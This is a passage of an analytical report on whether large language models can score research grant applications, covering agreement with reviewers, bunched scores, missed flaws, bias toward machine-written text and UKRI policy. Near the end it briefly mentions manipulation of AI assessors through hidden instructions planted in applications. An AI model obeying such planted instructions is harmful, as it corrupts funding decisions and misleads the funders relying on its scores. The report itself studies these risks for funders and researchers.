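This conversion is exact for ordinary correlations and roughly right for rank correlations. With three reviewers, it raises Gemma's correlation from 0.19 (0.186 before rounding) to 0.26, which matches what Thelwall and colleagues found. It raises a fourth human reviewer's correlation from 0.24 to 0.34, which is the fairer figure to compare with Gemma's 0.26.

Neither figure could get near 1. If the reviewers' disagreements are random, even an assessor that perfectly predicted the average opinion of reviewers in general would correlate at only about 0.70 with the average of three. The UKRI reviewers were not unusually inconsistent. An earlier analysis of 4,000 social science applications, cited by Thelwall and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.2 between reviewers.

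The panel members agreed with each other much more, even though they scored only shortlisted applications, which tend to be closer in quality. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panel members may use the scale more consistently. Unlike the LLM, the panel members had also read the same reviews before scoring, so some of their agreement probably came from the reviewers. An LLM given those reviews might do better than 0.14. Thelwall and colleagues consider LLM scores currently too weak to replace experts at the panel stage.

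### What a correlation of 0.26 is worth

Rank correlations are hard to interpret, so Thelwall and colleagues also calculated Kendall's tau, which is the share of application pairs that the LLM and the reviewers put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the share in the same order is (1 + tau) / 2. Gemma's tau was between 0.15 and 0.22, depending on the call. A funder who used Gemma to pick the better of two applications would therefore agree with the reviewers' average 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

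If scores are roughly normally distributed, a fourth human reviewer would agree with the other three about 62% of the time, only slightly more often than Gemma does. But these percentages cover all pairs of applications, including those in which the reviewers thought one far better than the other. Near the funding cut-off, where scores are similar, both Gemma and the extra reviewer would probably do little better than chance.

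Thelwall and colleagues think that LLM scores might help to identify the weakest applications for quick rejection, or replace one of the reviewers. Under the same assumption, a funder that rejected the fifth of applications Gemma scored lowest would lose about 10% of the applications in the reviewers' top fifth. Rejecting a fifth at random would lose 20% of them, and using a single human reviewer's scores would lose about 8%. So the LLM's scores contain useful information and are not much worse than one more reviewer's, but one in ten of the best applications is a lot to lose if no person checks the rejections.

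### Bunched scores

In the first EPSRC call, Gemma's scores had a standard deviation of 0.29, against 0.82 for the reviewers' scores. About two thirds of Gemma's scores therefore fell between 4.4 and 5.0, and the model rated most applications between "very good" and "excellent". The standard deviations in the other three calls were similar, at 0.25 to 0.35 for Gemma and 0.81 to 0.87 for the reviewers.

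In the first ESRC call, Gemma's scores bunched more tightly when the prompt explained the criteria at length than when it only named them. The average rose from 4.41 to 4.82, and the standard deviation fell from 0.47 to 0.29.

Widely spread scores are not a sign of good judgement either. With the long prompt, the scores from Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the study, had a standard deviation of 1.59 in the first EPSRC call, almost twice that of the reviewers' scores. But it ranked applications substantially worse than the 27B version.

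Commercial models also give high scores within a narrow range. Li, Zhao and Sun (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Plus score 12 real grant proposals from 1 to 4. The models' scores clustered between 3.2 and 3.8, while human reviewers averaged 2.5.

A funder can stretch bunched scores to match the human scale without changing the ranking. To give Gemma's scores in the first EPSRC call the same spread as the reviewers', the funder would multiply each score's distance from the average by 2.8. This would also multiply any error, so a bonus of 0.1 for style would become 0.28 and affect an applicant's rank as much as before.

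### Titles and summaries

Thelwall and colleagues regard their low correlations as conservative because of the missing sections, but a smaller experiment suggests that more text might not have helped much. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall had six models score 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994, which are available because Swedish law makes official records public. The researchers gave the models either the title and summary alone or the full proposal text as well, and averaged five scores per model for each version.

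The highest correlation with the experts' average was 0.33, from Gemma 3 27B using only titles and summaries. With the full text, Gemma's correlation fell to 0.24. Qwen 3 32B's was 0.25 either way, and DeepSeek R1 32B's fell from 0.21 to 0.12. With so few applications, these differences could be due to chance, but the models showed no sign of agreeing more closely with the experts when they read the whole proposal.

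Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are "clearly pattern-based guesses" rather than meaningful evaluations. The models do as well without the methods section, so they can't be getting much from checking the methods. They may have learned which topics and approaches experts tend to like, which a summary would reveal. They may also respond to how the summary is written, and the summary is the part of an application that a chatbot can most easily improve.

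Human experts may rely on summaries too, so this result alone is not strong evidence against the LLMs. But the experts agreed with each other much more than with the LLMs. For the 26 applications that two expert panels scored, the correlation between the panels was 0.62, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.81. The experts had an advantage because they knew who the applicants were, and fellowships depend heavily on the person. The researchers removed personal information from the text they gave the LLMs.

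### Planted flaws

Another way to test an LLM assessor is to add flaws to an application on purpose and check whether the LLM detects them. Thorne and colleagues did this with six EPSRC computer science proposals and 42 kinds of flaw, such as inflated budgets, missing key staff, shortened timetables and unexplained acronyms. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, reviewed the proposals in three ways. It read the whole proposal in one pass, reviewed it section by section, or simulated five reviewers with different priorities, such as a "Cost Analyst" and a "Methodological Sceptic", and then combined their reviews.

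Overall, the reviews caught 21% of the flaws. The table shows the detection rates for the first two arrangements, with each partial detection counted as half.

| Type of flaw | Whole proposal in one pass | Section by section |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with the funding call | 36% | 53% |
| Funding | 27% | 39% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% |
| Team's competence | 9% | 13% |
| Impact | 5% | 32% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% |

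The five-reviewer version cost much more to run than the single pass but did no better. The highest rates, for mismatches with the call, may overstate the model's ability, because the researchers made those changes in the call document, not the proposal. They suspect that the model had learned in training what such documents normally contain.

None of the arrangements detected any of the unexplained acronyms or missing connecting words. Thorne and colleagues think LLMs tend to interpret unclear passages without reporting that they are unclear. But some of the flaws were subtle, and the study didn't test whether people would have spotted them.

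This makes it less likely that LLMs favour machine-written text because they mark people down for confusing passages, since an LLM that fails to detect such passages is unlikely to penalise them. In the physics experiment, the LLMs scored machine-written plans more than a point higher for clarity than human ones, probably because of something else, such as a tidy structure. Those LLMs were much larger than GPT-OSS-20B, though, and may detect more confusing passages.

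The model's scores were also unstable. When it read the whole proposal in one pass, only about 14% of the variation in its scores reflected differences between the versions of the proposals, and the rest was mostly variation between runs. Reviewing section by section raised that share to 50%. By the standard formula, averaging ten runs, as Thelwall and colleagues did, would raise the 14% to about 62%, but it wouldn't catch a flaw that every run misses.

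The model's comments emphasised different things from the experts'. The model often raised specific compliance points, such as data protection law and environmental sustainability, where experienced reviewers would just confirm that the ethics section was adequate. If an LLM's scores reflect the same emphasis, applications that cover every item would benefit, and machine-written applications tend to do this.

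### Screening and beam time

An LLM did poorly at early screening of research proposals in India. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a simple keyword search on 959 proposals to a national programme, 323 of which a committee had chosen for expert review. The LLM kept 46% of those 323 and wrongly excluded 175, while the keyword search kept 79% and wrongly excluded 68.

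Part of the difference is that the LLM was stricter, keeping only 244 proposals while the keyword search kept 370. A fairer test would have had both keep the same number. The LLM saw only each proposal's objectives and judged whether they fitted the programme's themes, not how good the research was. Nagarajappa and colleagues don't name the model, so another LLM or a looser prompt might have done much better. Still, the result suggests to funders that a simpler and more transparent tool may beat an LLM at triage.

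The most favourable result comes from a physics facility. In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) ranked requests for time on three neutron instruments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the better proposal from every possible pair in a round, and the researchers built a ranking from the wins and losses. This avoids bunched scores, but the number of comparisons grows quickly, reaching 1,225 for a round of 50 proposals. The correlation with the human ranking was typically around 0.6, but ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the round.

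That is far higher than in the UKRI study, but the method inflates it somewhat. The researchers broke ties in each ranking using the scores from the other, so every tie became an agreement. The researchers also report that the LLM was no worse than people at identifying proposals that would lead to publications. On their measure, a ranking unrelated to publications would score about 0.5. For one of the instruments, the LLM scored 0.48 and the human reviewers 0.47, so neither was useful as a predictor.

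### Stronger models

The UKRI and Swedish studies used models small enough for a funder to run on its own machines. The best models available now are far more capable, but researchers have mostly tested stronger models on conference papers, which are much easier to obtain than grant applications.

Model size seems to matter when language models score papers. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), GPT-5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the average human score, compared with −0.02 for a Llama model and 0.09 for a Qwen model. All three models scored the papers higher than people did, with averages of 6.8 for GPT-5 and 7.9 for the other two, compared with 4.3 for people. GPT-5's scores also varied less than people's, with a standard deviation of 1.0 compared with 1.9.

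*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) makes the fairer comparison with a single reviewer, using submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. It took one of each paper's three human reviewers and measured how well that person and an LLM each agreed with the average of the other two. On 99 papers, the correlation with that average was 0.44 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.23 for the single reviewer. On another 119 papers, it was 0.31 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.32 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.14 for the single reviewer. By the formula above, the same test on the UKRI applications would give about 0.24 for Gemma and 0.31 for a single reviewer. So the strongest LLMs may now predict other reviewers' opinions better than one reviewer does, at least for finished papers in machine learning. Grant applications propose work that nobody has done yet, which may be harder for an LLM to judge.

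The LLMs' results depend on the scale they use for scoring. For these correlations, the models placed each paper on a percentile scale. On an earlier set of papers, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* compared percentiles with ordinary ratings by measuring how often an accepted paper scored above a rejected one, counting ties as half. With ratings, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 49% and GPT-6 Astra 51%, no better than chance. With percentiles, they reached 66% and 72%. Bunched ratings can therefore hide much of what a model has picked up about quality, and a funder that asks only for a score from 1 to 6 may lose some of that information.

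An LLM that agreed more closely with experts wouldn't necessarily favour machine-written text less. Liu and colleagues' two main LLM assessors were much stronger than Gemma 3 27B, yet they overrated machine-written plans by more than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

### Applications without labels

None of these studies of real proposals tested whether LLMs prefer machine-written text, because none recorded how applicants had written their proposals. Some of the UKRI applicants in 2023 may have used ChatGPT, which had only recently come out, but nobody knows which ones. The correlations mostly describe how LLMs rank human-written proposals against each other, and they may not hold for a funding call in which many applicants use AI.

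A funder also couldn't detect the preference from the correlation between Gemma's scores and the reviewers'. Suppose that half the applications in a call are machine-written, that they are as good as the others on average, and that Gemma gives each of them an extra 0.3 points, about one standard deviation of its scores. The bonus increases the variance of Gemma's scores by a quarter, which divides the correlation by √1.25, so it falls only from 0.26 to 0.23. In a call with 700 applications, chance could easily cause a difference of that size, yet the bonus would move many applicants a long way up or down the ranking.

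The UKRI study team also plans to simulate adding LLM scores to the review process and examine the effects on equality and diversity, according to the University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?*. To include people who write without AI in that analysis, the team would need to find out which applicants did so.

The Swedish experiment accidentally came close to testing whether a model favours its own wording. Some applicants had written in English and others in Swedish, and Sandström and Thelwall used Gemma 3 27B to translate the Swedish applications. Gemma then scored its own translations alongside English that people had written. Experts had scored both groups in 1994, so one could compare the gap between the groups in Gemma's scores with the gap in the experts' scores. However, the published results don't separate the groups. Even if they did,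 the comparison would be only a rough guide, because applicants who chose to write in English may have differed in other ways and the experts had read the originals.

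## What the preference costs applicants who write unassisted

Nobody has yet shown that an applicant lost a grant because an LLM preferred machine-written text. The argument that this could happen has four premises:

- LLM assessors overrate machine-written applications.
- Some applicants write without AI.
- The LLM's score affects the funding decision.
- Nothing later in the process corrects the error.

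If any of these is false, the preference does not harm unassisted applicants. The evidence of overrating comes mostly from short texts, especially the one-page physics plans in Liu and colleagues' study, where the excess gap was about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. This is fairly good evidence that the preference exists, but nobody has measured it on full applications.

LLM scores affect few funding decisions so far. CRANE's AI tool did reject proposals before anyone had read them, but CRANE agreed to reassess them. At UKRI the question is still at the research stage, and the project testing LLMs in different roles is meant to produce policy recommendations, according to UKRI's *Data for Metascience Successful Projects* (2025).

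### How a fair score can lose a grant

In the physics experiment, the LLMs gave the human plans about the same scores as the reviewers did. The people who wrote those plans could still lose out to higher-scoring applications, because a funder with limited money can't support every application above a fixed mark.

With a fixed budget, favouring some applicants puts others at a disadvantage. Suppose there are 100 applications for 20 grants, and an unassisted applicant ranks 18th on merit. If the LLM scores her application correctly but overrates some machine-written ones, so that five move from below her to above her, she drops to 23rd and gets no grant. Munger, in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, calls competition for grants purely zero-sum. A better-written application only changes who gets the money, whereas better papers at least add to knowledge.

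An applicant who writes unassisted would find it hard to notice a preference for machine-written text. She can see her own reviews but not other people's, and hers would look fair because they are fair. She would have to object that a machine-written application scored too high, without having read it.

### Who writes without AI

Researchers usually estimate AI use from wording, since most applicants don't say how they wrote their proposals. Qian, Wen and colleagues did this for two US funders, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026). They obtained about 1,600 NSF and 4,100 NIH proposals, including unsuccessful ones, from two large universities for 2021 to 2025. They also analysed about 131,000 public awards.

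To identify AI wording, the researchers took 6,000 abstracts from 2021 for each agency and had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points, then rewrite it in full. They compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. For example, if a word appears in 2% of human sentences, 12% of GPT-3.5's and 4% of those in a new batch, about a fifth of the new batch is probably LLM-modified, because 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%. The real method combines many words and finds the share of LLM-modified sentences that best fits them all.

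The estimated share of sentences with LLM wording rose sharply from 2023. Abstracts from 2023 to 2025 fell into two groups, one with almost no LLM wording and one centred on about 10% to 15% of sentences. This suggests that many researchers still wrote with little or no AI.

The figure of 10% to 15% also suggests that many AI users only polished their abstracts. An abstract in which an LLM changed one sentence in eight isn't machine-written in the sense used here. But the method may miss a lot of LLM text, because it detects patterns typical of GPT-3.5 and newer models may write differently.

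*LLM-assisted proposal writing in competitive R&D funding* (Santoleri, Rentocchini and Lelli, 2026) covers all applications by firms to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. By the end of 2024, about 40% of the abstracts contained LLM-modified text, and the rest contained none that the researchers could detect.

UKRI doesn't publish unsuccessful applications, so the evidence from UKRI covers only funded ones. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) counted 68 words and phrases typical of LLMs in 221,425 abstracts of projects funded by NSF, NIH and UKRI. In the UKRI abstracts, these terms became 54% more frequent after ChatGPT's release. The rise was largest at Innovate UK and the biology council, and smallest at the arts and humanities council and the environment council. These differences matter most in calls that cover several fields, because applicants in a single-field call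 compete mainly with people whose writing habits are like their own.

The same words became less common at NSF and UKRI in 2026, but this doesn't necessarily mean that researchers are giving up AI. Naser points out that newer models may use these words less and that writers may have learned to avoid them. AI agents can now draft whole applications, so the share of unassisted applicants is probably smaller than the 2024 and 2025 figures suggest, though nobody knows by how much.

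Some applicants avoid AI because of the rules. Since July 2025, NIH has refused to treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as original work, though it allows limited help, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). NSF encourages applicants to disclose how they used AI. *Horizon Europe & Eureka*, a guide from the Dutch government agency RVO, tells applicants to disclose any use of AI and to consider a written agreement with their partners. Others may not want to give an unpublished idea to a chatbot, or may prefer to write for themselves.

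Times Higher Education reported that Rees and Wilsdon think a ban like NIH's is "impossible to enforce". If they are right, a funder that combined such a ban with an LLM assessor could favour applicants who broke the rule over those who followed it.

### What a bonus does to the odds

A simple model shows how much a preference could matter. Its inputs are invented, so the results are illustrations, not measurements.

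Suppose 100 people apply with machine-written text and 100 without AI. The two groups' applications are equally good, and the LLM's scores follow the same normal distribution (a bell curve) in each. The LLM then adds a fixed bonus to every machine-written application. The funder supports the 40 highest-scoring applications, or 20%, which is close to UKRI's recent award rate.

Without a bonus, each group would expect 20 grants. With a bonus of half a standard deviation, the AI users get about 27 and the unassisted writers 13. With a bonus of a full standard deviation, the split is 33 to 7.

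These figures come from finding the cut-off, c, at which the two groups' success rates average 20%:

½ × [1 − Φ(c)] + ½ × [1 − Φ(c − d)] = 0.20.

Here d is the bonus in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. If d is 1, the cutoff c is 1.45, so an unassisted application must be 1.45 standard deviations above average to win, while a machine-written one needs to be only 0.45 above. Without the bonus, both would need to be 0.84 above.

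If the LLM is used only for triage and removes the lower half of applications, then with a full bonus it would let through 69% of the machine-written applications and 31% of the unassisted ones. If it removed only the lowest fifth, it would reject 7% of the machine-written applications and 33% of the unassisted ones.

If the LLM is one of three reviewers whose scores count equally, a full bonus raises the average by a third of a standard deviation of a single reviewer's scores. But averages vary less than single scores, because some of the reviewers' disagreements cancel out. With the correlations that Thelwall and colleagues found (0.24 between reviewers and 0.19 between Gemma and a reviewer), the averages have a standard deviation of about 0.69 instead of 1. A full bonus is therefore worth about 0.49 standard deviations in the final ranking, so adding two human reviewers cuts it roughly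 in half.

| How the funder uses the LLM | Bonus (standard deviations) | Machine-written | Unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone chooses the top 20% | 0.5 | 27% | 13% |
| LLM alone chooses the top 20% | 1 | 33% | 7% |
| LLM is one of three reviewers, top 20% win | 0.5 | 23% | 17% |
| LLM is one of three reviewers, top 20% win | 1 | 27% | 13% |
| LLM removes half in triage (share that survives) | 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
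| LLM removes half in triage (share that survives) | 1 | 69% | 31% |

LLM scores are often bunched together, so a bonus of a few tenths of a point can be large in standard deviations. If machine-written applications received a bonus of 0.3 points on UKRI's six-point scale, and scores were as spread out as the reviewers' in the first EPSRC call, 25% of machine-written applications would succeed, compared with 15% of unassisted ones. If scores were as bunched as Gemma's, the rates would be 33% and 7%.

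Bunching has the opposite effect if the funder averages raw LLM scores with human ones. Gemma's scores vary so little that the human scores largely determine the ranking, and the same 0.3-point bonus would give success rates of about 23% and 17%. But the LLM's judgement of merit would then have little effect on the ranking either. If the funder stretched Gemma's scores to match the spread of the reviewers' scores before averaging, the bonus would grow too, and the rates would be 27% and 13%.

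The model gives every machine-written application the same bonus, but in the physics experiment, ChatGPT's plans gained about twice as much as Claude's or DeepSeek's, so some AI users might gain little. The model also leaves out applicants who use AI only to polish their text. If their bonus is smaller, they would fall between applicants who write unassisted and those who submit machine-written text.

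### What later reviewers can put right

Suppose an LLM that gives machine-written text the full bonus removes half the applications, and human reviewers without that preference then fund the best 40% of the rest. Suppose also that, apart from the bonus, the LLM's scores correlate with the reviewers' at 0.26, as Gemma's did at UKRI. About 26% of the AI users would get a grant, compared with 14% of those who wrote unassisted. If the reviewers had chosen at random from the same applications, the figures would have been 28% and 12%. Even fair reviewers would therefore correct little of this gap, because they never see the applications that the LLM removed.

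A preference for machine-written text would do less harm in triage if the LLM were better at judging research. If its scores matched the reviewers' exactly apart from the bonus, both groups would have a success rate of 20%. Triage would still remove more unassisted applications, but only those less than half a standard deviation above average, none of which would have won anyway.

People could also check the rejected applications, as they do at "la Caixa". That should help if they form their own opinion, but less if they only look for a reason to overrule the LLM.

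A panel can in principle correct an LLM reviewer. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that one purpose of a panel's discussion may be to discard obviously biased or incorrect reviews. But a slightly generous review of a competent, well-organised application is unlikely to look obviously wrong. Panel members also read the reviews before they give their preliminary scores, so the LLM's review may influence those scores.

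### Whether human reviewers already reward AI use

If human reviewers also favour AI-assisted applications, unassisted applicants are already at a disadvantage, and an LLM assessor would increase it only if its preference were stronger.

Qian and colleagues looked for such an advantage in the confidential proposals. They compared proposals by the same researcher, so that differences in ability between applicants wouldn't distort the result, and adjusted for field, year and the amount requested. At NIH, proposals at the 75th percentile of LLM use were about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding than those at the 25th. At NSF, they found no statistically significant difference.

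Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* reports that, as far as Qian knows, both agencies rely on human reviewers. Qian suggests that reviewers may favour incremental, practical projects and that an LLM may help applicants fit that template, but he calls this speculation.

In the model above, a bonus of about 0.14 standard deviations would produce a gap of 4 percentage points (22% against 18%). So even if AI use caused the whole difference at NIH, the bonus from human reviewers would be much smaller than the LLM bonuses in the table. The comparison is rough because the NIH figure is for heavier versus lighter AI use, not machine-written versus unassisted text.

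The association also doesn't prove that AI use caused the success. The same researcher may use AI more for some projects, perhaps conventional ones that are ready to go, and these may be easier to fund anyway. Researchers may also have become better applicants over the same years that they took up AI. The proposals came from only two universities, and the estimates of AI use rely on abstracts, so they miss AI use elsewhere in the proposal.

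The lack of an effect at NSF is uncertain too. There were fewer than half as many NSF proposals as NIH ones, so a small advantage would have been harder to detect. The agencies also differed after the award, when high LLM use went with about 5% more publications at NIH but no detectable difference at NSF. This contrast persisted when Qian and colleagues looked only at biomedical and clinical research, so differences between fields can't easily explain it.

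In Europe, by contrast, Santoleri and colleagues found that firms whose proposals relied heavily on LLM text scored lower and were less likely to win funding, while partial use made little difference. But when they tracked resubmitted proposals, they found no sign that adopting AI had lowered the scores. A likely explanation is that weaker applicants relied on AI more. Similarly, the NIH result could have arisen because researchers used AI more on their stronger proposals.

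Together, these studies don't show that human reviewers consistently reward AI use. So if an LLM assessor strongly preferred machine-written text, unassisted applicants would face a mostly new disadvantage.

### Crowded scores in EU fellowships

Very small differences already decide some competitions. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, studied the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, where very few proposals now fall below the quality threshold. They argue that AI-assisted writing has separated a proposal's form from its scientific substance, and that choosing between so many high-scoring proposals now resembles a lottery.

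Small differences in score decided who was funded in the 2025 round, according to European Commission figures. In physics, 51% of the 1,669 proposals for the European fellowships scored 90 or more out of 100, and the cut-off for funding was 97. About 161 proposals scored at least 97. Another 87 or so scored at least 96 but less than 97, so any of them would have reached the cut-off with one extra point for style.

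It is less clear that AI caused the crowding. Munger notes that the distribution of scores was very stable from 2018 to 2024 and then jumped in 2025. ChatGPT came out in 2022, so one might expect an earlier change if its release were the cause. Better models or late adoption could explain the delay.

But 2025 was unusual in other ways. Applications rose from 10,360 to about 17,000, and the success rate fell from 16.4% to 9.6%, according to Science|Business' *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*. Science|Business' earlier *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* gives a different likely reason for the surge: the EU was encouraging researchers to come to Europe after the US cut science funding and cracked down on immigration. Stronger candidates from abroad could have raised the scores without help from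 AI.

An LLM assessor's preference would matter most among proposals that people can't rank. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that funders who now use random selection might use LLM decisions instead. A fair draw gives equally good applicants the same chance. Replacing it with an LLM that prefers machine-written text would make the choice less fair, although it would look more reasoned. If an LLM with a full bonus chose half of a tied group split equally between machine-written and unassisted applications, it would select 69% of the machine-written ones and 31% of the unassisted ones.

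### Applicants who write in a second language

AI help can also make a competition fairer. Santoleri and colleagues found that AI-assisted writing was more common among firms in countries with lower English proficiency, and among younger and less innovative firms. They conclude that it may lower barriers to taking part. A researcher with a good project and awkward English can now submit a fluent application without paying a translator or an editor.

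An LLM assessor might penalise awkward English and separately reward machine-written text. The table shows how these effects could combine for four equally good applications, with an invented penalty and bonus of 0.3 points each.

| Applicant | Without AI | With AI | With AI, if the LLM gave no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Non-native speaker with awkward English | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

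AI closes the gap between the native and the non-native speaker if both use it. But if the non-native speaker writes without AI, she scores 0.6 points below the applicants who use it, twice as far behind as the native speaker would be without AI. She may be avoiding AI because of a funder's rules, or because chatbots work badly in her own language.

A ban on AI would bring back the original gap of 0.3 points between the two speakers. Removing the assessor's bonus for machine-written text would instead let non-native speakers, whom AI helps most, keep the benefit of fluent English, while native speakers who write for themselves would lose nothing. The non-native speaker who writes alone would still be 0.3 points behind unless the LLM also stopped penalising her English.

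### The pressure to use AI

The disadvantage of writing without AI depends on how many other applicants use it. The next table uses the same model but varies the share of applicants who use AI. The bonus is full, the LLM makes the decisions alone, and the top 20% of applicants receive grants.

| Share using AI | Success rate with AI | Success rate without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% | 7% |
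| 90% | 22% | 4% |

When few applicants use AI, those who do gain a lot and the others each lose a little. When nearly everyone uses it, users have a 22% chance of success, barely more than the 20% they would have if nobody used it. But anyone who stopped would see their chance fall to 4%. Applicants could therefore feel forced to use AI even if they would all prefer a competition without it.

AI users have a second advantage because they can apply more often. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, Rees says that with AI agents the marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero. Someone with a 10% chance each time has a 19% chance of at least one grant from two independent applications, and a 41% chance from five. This advantage exists whoever assesses the applications, so removing the LLM's preference wouldn't affect it.

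Thelwall and colleagues warn that applicants may start to write for AI rather than for experts. How much they do so probably depends on who makes the final decision. Some human reviewers in the physics experiment disliked the generic timelines and long lists of tools in the machine-written plans. If experts still decide, an applicant who copies an LLM's style too closely may score higher in triage but lower with the panel.

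If most applicants adopt the same style, their ideas might become more alike too. Qian and colleagues used a language model trained on scientific papers to measure how different each abstract was from everything the same agency had funded in the previous year. They ranked the abstracts from least to most distinctive. When they compared projects by the same researcher, awards with high LLM use ranked about 5 percentile points lower than those with low use at NSF, and about 4 points lower at NIH. Proposals from the two universities, both funded and unfunded, showed the same tendency.

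To test whether LLMs just make different ideas sound alike, the researchers measured the distinctiveness of the 2021 abstracts again after GPT-3.5 had rewritten them. The average hardly changed, which suggests that the measure mostly reflects a project's content and not its wording. However, people may use AI more for conventional projects, in which case AI isn't making their ideas more conventional. The link between AI use and distinctiveness also depends somewhat on the method of detecting AI use. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used a Gemini model instead of GPT-3.5 as the example of LLM writing.

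If AI makes proposals more conventional, it could help individual applicants but harm research as a whole. Qian makes this point in Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026), describing a collective "convergence" of ideas. The extra publications at NIH fit his concern, since most were not among the most highly cited papers. But the study could follow awards for only one or two years, and important work often takes longer to be recognised.

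## How UKRI and other funders have approached automated review

UKRI lets applicants use AI but bars its reviewers from using it to assess applications. It is also paying researchers to find out whether LLMs could do part of the reviewers' work. Most other funders also exclude AI from scientific judgements. A few use it to remove applications early, and the UK cybersecurity network CRANE did so without anyone checking the rejections.

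### UKRI's rules on generative AI

UKRI expects applicants to disclose substantive use of generative AI, such as developing a hypothesis or writing an abstract. Under UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, as it stood in July 2026, this disclosure doesn't affect the assessment. Applicants needn't disclose "minimal" use, which includes translating an application into English, improving the English and cutting the word count. They must not let AI generate a whole application, or a section of one, without human involvement.

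These categories don't separate machine-written text from unassisted text. If an LLM translates an entire application, the text is machine-written, but the applicant has nothing to disclose. Someone who gets a hypothesis from a chatbot and then writes every word herself should disclose the chatbot's help. UKRI therefore can't tell from disclosures alone who wrote without AI.

Under UKRI's general policy, reviewers and panel members may use generative AI only to improve the language of their own reviews, and they must not enter any part of the application into an AI tool. UKRI's instructions to reviewers have been stricter, ruling out AI even for spelling. UKRI also tells assessors not to speculate about whether an applicant used AI.

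That last rule would be hard to enforce on an LLM assessor. A funder could add it to the prompt, but when Jadhav and colleagues told two LLMs to ignore style, both still took points off essays for informal and non-native phrasing. An LLM could also score familiar wording higher without classifying the author.

### From released applications to the eight measures

In 2025, UKRI gave research teams access to past applications. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that UKRI shared up to 2,000 of them to find out whether generative AI could ease the burden on reviewers.

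The University of Sheffield's part of the work aimed to assess whether it is reasonable to give LLMs any role in reviewing grant proposals, according to the university's *Prof Mike Thelwall wins grant to use large language models*. The main result so far is that Thelwall and colleagues found weak agreement between LLMs and reviewers.

The Open University, working with Sheffield and the University of Salford, planned to simulate panels with an LLM in each of four roles, from triage to scoring single criteria. According to the Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant*, the team would measure the consistency of decisions, the turnaround time and the reviewers' workload. An LLM that overrated every machine-written application by the same amount could do well on all three measures.

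The team aimed to deliver a blueprint for funders by October 2026. At the end of September, The Open University's *Three new UKRI projects strengthen KMi’s leadership in AI for Metascience* still described the project as current and announced two related ones. The first, worth about £100,000, will build a toolkit that lets UKRI explore how different uses of AI would change rankings and workload. The second, worth about £300,000, will test whether AI-assisted assessment can resist manipulation. Its partners include "la Caixa", and it was due to start in December 2026 and run for 18 months.

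Research on manipulation is relevant to machine-text preference, since an applicant might adopt a style only because LLMs score it higher. But most people who write with AI aren't trying to manipulate anyone. A safeguard designed to detect tricks, such as hidden instructions to the assessor, would miss an ordinary machine-written application that gains a few tenths of a point from this preference.

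UKRI has also received more cautious advice from a review it commissioned of the evidence on how funders could use AI. In that review, *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation*, Nafizah, Salihu and Jibril (2025) concluded that AI can save time in administrative stages such as pre-screening and classifying applications, but advised against using it for peer review or final funding decisions. Their advice is not UKRI policy, and they warned that the evidence was sparse and came mostly from outside research funding.

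The risk of bias in pre-screening depends largely on which tasks a funder includes in it. Checking whether an application includes a budget gives an LLM little opportunity to reward good prose, but removing weak applications involves judging the research, even if the funder describes the step as administrative.

Pressure for faster decisions increased in July 2026, when UKRI published its strategy for 2026 to 2031 and promised to cut processing times by at least half. According to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026), UKRI wants to reduce the median processing time from 195 days to 90 for projects that applicants propose themselves, and from 127 days to 60 for targeted calls. The strategy also includes a general plan to explore AI across the funding process. Salmon reports that chief executive Ian Chapman told MPs UKRI had "gulped" when he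 set the target.

Early savings may be small. Wonkhe's *UKRI's new strategy* points out that testing new methods takes staff time, and that UKRI expects only a modest reduction by April 2027 in its plan.

In September 2026, UKRI announced eight measures that it would bring together from October:

- limiting applications to some high-volume calls, in partnership with research organisations
- making larger and longer awards for government priorities
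- giving programme directors more freedom to choose how to assess each call
- verifying applicants in person, for example by interview, for higher-risk awards
- having applicants review one another's proposals in more high-volume calls
- testing a first sift by UKRI staff, including desk rejection
- trialling weighted criteria that balance excellence against a call's strategic aims
- exploring AI-assisted assessment, starting with a trial on past applications

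Only the last of these gives AI a part in judging applications, though the first could do so indirectly. When UKRI limits how many applications a university may submit, the university has to choose between its own researchers. Salmon notes that an earlier review for UKRI identified this as a risk, because universities may have less experience of selection and make worse decisions. A university short of time could use an LLM to choose, and UKRI would never see the rejected applications.

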